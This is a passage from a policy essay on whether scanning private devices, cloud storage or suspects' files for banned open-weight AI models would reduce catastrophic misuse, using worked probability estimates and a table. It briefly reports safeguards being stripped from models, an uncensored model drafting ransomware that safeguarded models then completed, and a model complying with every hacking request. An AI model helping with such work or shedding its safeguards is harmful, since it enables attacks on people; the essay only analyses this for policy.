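Smaller models soon catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. If this estimate still holds, and the best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed ones, the models a home computer can run are only about two to eight months behind the best open-weight models.

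This matters most in biology, because the steps for making a known pathogen don't change. Once a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card could guide someone through those steps, its weights file would stay dangerous for years.

### What someone could use instead

Anyone who lost a banned model would have many others to choose from. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards removed by users. They also report that OpenAI decided to release its gpt-oss models in 2025 after training them to perform malicious tasks and concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks. If OpenAI was right, deleting every copy of gpt-oss would have prevented very little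 harm.

Some foreign models already comply with harmful requests without being altered. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model agreed to every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. Safeguards can also be removed from models that refuse. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. It also describes an experiment in which an uncensored model wrote the first version of some ransomware, and more capable models with their safeguards intact then made it work. A criminal who lost the best model to scanning could combine others in the same way.

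If a ban covered only one of many equally capable models, need might be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the 2.5 per cent in the example would fall to 0.25 per cent. A ban on every open-weight model with the dangerous ability would make substitutes harder to find, so each copy a scanner found would matter more. The scanner would also report many more people who use such models for ordinary work.

Even then, a criminal could use a model on a server in a country without the ban, hijack someone else's copy or mislead a commercial model. A criminal would most need the banned model if it were far ahead of other models in one dangerous skill and commercial providers reliably refused to help with that skill. Something close to this could happen in biology, where a developer might publish a specialised model without realising what it could do.

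### Whether a match would come in time

Some attacks finish too quickly for scanning to stop them. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal group that used AI agents to steal thousands of login details within hours. If a device is scanned once a day and someone must review the match before the police act, such an attack will be over long before they arrive. Scanning would have a better chance of catching the attackers earlier, while they were building and testing their system.

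A biological attack would take much longer, possibly months, because the person would need to obtain materials, learn laboratory techniques and recover from failed attempts. A match at any point in that time might come early enough to prevent the attack, if the reviewers recognised it as urgent. They might have no reason to, because thousands of curious hobbyists would trigger the same match.

At the other extreme, someone can make the first abuse image within minutes of installing an image generator, so a scan would usually come too late to prevent it. The scan could still stop the person from making thousands more.

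### Deterrence and displacement

The formula leaves out people who delete their copies for fear of being caught. They could matter more than the people the scanner finds. Suppose scanning frightened a fifth of would-be attackers into deleting the model, and the rest faced the same odds as before. The harm prevented would be 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.07, or 7 per cent, most of it through deterrence. This assumes that those who delete the model are as dangerous as those who keep it, which is unlikely.

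There is no direct evidence on model weights yet, because the British possession offence is not in force. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. His estimate may not apply to possession, because research needs salaries, investors and a reputation, while keeping a file in a drawer needs none of these. Much of the effect would also come from the ban itself, so the benefit of scanning is only the deterrence it adds.

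Scanning might reduce the danger a good deal, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. In April 2009, a Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who illegally shared music and films. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16 per cent. The effect had almost disappeared six months later, probably because the authorities did little to enforce the law. Compulsory scanning would be much harder to ignore, but people who want prohibited weights may be more willing to take risks than file-sharers, most of whom only wanted free music.

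Offenders who are not deterred may change their methods. Kapoor and colleagues expect people who make fake sexual images to move to small encrypted platforms or the dark web if larger sites remove their work. After police broke into EncroChat in 2020, many of its users moved to another encrypted service, Sky ECC. Police were reading Sky ECC messages too within a year, but a file that never leaves home is easier to hide than conversations with other criminals. If such changes halved the scanner's reach, the original 2.5 per cent would become 1.25 per cent.

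Not everyone would hide prohibited weights. In an American study of people arrested in 2000 and 2001 for possessing child abuse images, only about a fifth had used any technical means to hide or protect the images. The figure is old, and the study could not include people who were careful enough to avoid arrest, but it still suggests that a scanner would catch some people who had good reason to expect one.

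### Three kinds of owner under four regimes

The four ways of enforcing a ban would affect different people. Casual users keep models out of curiosity or for ordinary work, and have probably forgotten some of the files on their disks. Device scanning would find most of their copies. Cloud scanning would find only those they had backed up, and police would have no reason to suspect most of these users.

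Both kinds of mass scanning would usually fail against a determined criminal, who would encrypt the file, alter it or keep it on a disconnected drive. A suspect search has a better chance, because criminals leave other evidence. The logs that Biasini studied exist only because their owners were careless, and victims, accomplices and payments can also lead police to a suspect. Even without any search of private storage, a cloud company's identity checks might stop a criminal who wanted to run a very large model.

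A state-backed group can keep the model on government computers abroad, where no domestic scanner would run. It may also use its victims' computers. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of breaking into organisations' cloud systems to run an open-weight model there, which hid its activity from AI companies. A cloud company's scan might find that copy, and the customer would be grateful. But the company can offer scans to customers who want them without searching everyone else's files.

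The table gives illustrative numbers for these differences. It keeps the assumption that half of serious misuse depends on private copies, and divides that half among the three kinds of owner. The baseline is a ban with no search of private storage, so the last column shows only what each search would add to the ban.

| | Casual user | Determined criminal | State-backed group | Serious misuse prevented |
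|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm from private copies | 5% | 60% | 35% | |
| Chance of having no substitute | 80% | 40% | 10% | |
| Copy found in time by device scanning | 70% | 10% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Copy found in time by provider scanning | 20% | 3% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Copy found in time by suspect search | 1% | 15% | 2% | 1.9% |
| No search of private storage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For device scanning, the calculation is 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.01 × 0.1), which comes to about 0.026, or 2.6 per cent. More than half of that comes from casual users, although they account for only a twentieth of the harm in the table. If they caused 1 per cent of it and criminals 64 per cent, device scanning would prevent 1.6 per cent of serious misuse and suspect searches 2.0 per cent. Whether searching everyone prevents more misuse than searching suspects therefore depends heavily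 on how dangerous casual users are, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

If a government did both, device scanning would add less than the table shows, because police would already have found some of the same criminals.

### A small reduction in a very large risk

For ordinary crime, a reduction of 2 or 3 per cent would be too small to justify searching every device in the country. The risk of a catastrophe could change that. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will use an AI model to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, so reducing it by 2.5 per cent would save an average of 2,500 lives a year, which few safety laws do. People who share Bostrom's fear of a single destructive individual can therefore accept every doubt about scanners and still support their use.

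The result depends almost entirely on the probability. At one in 100,000, the same scanner would save 25 lives a year on average. We can't tell from past attacks which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody has yet caused a disaster of this kind with AI.

Opponents can also object that the 2.5 per cent figure is an average over all serious misuse, and that the people most likely to cause a pandemic would be the hardest for a scanner to reach. If the scanner reached 2 per cent of them instead of 20 per cent, it would prevent 0.25 per cent of the harm, or 250 deaths a year at the higher probability.

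A supporter of scanning could answer that an expert virologist has little need of a model, while a novice who depends on one may also be careless with files. Biasini found that novices could use AI to make working malware, but the malware was limited and they struggled to improve it. Experienced criminals got far more from the same kinds of tools. If biology is similar, the people a scanner would catch most easily are also the least likely to succeed.

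Hiding a file takes much less skill than growing a virus, and anyone can get instructions for encrypting a folder from a lawful chatbot. To prevent a pandemic, a scanner would have to catch someone who could carry out months of difficult laboratory work but had not taken ten minutes to hide the model. Such people may exist, since intelligent criminals make stupid mistakes, but nobody knows how much of the danger comes from them.
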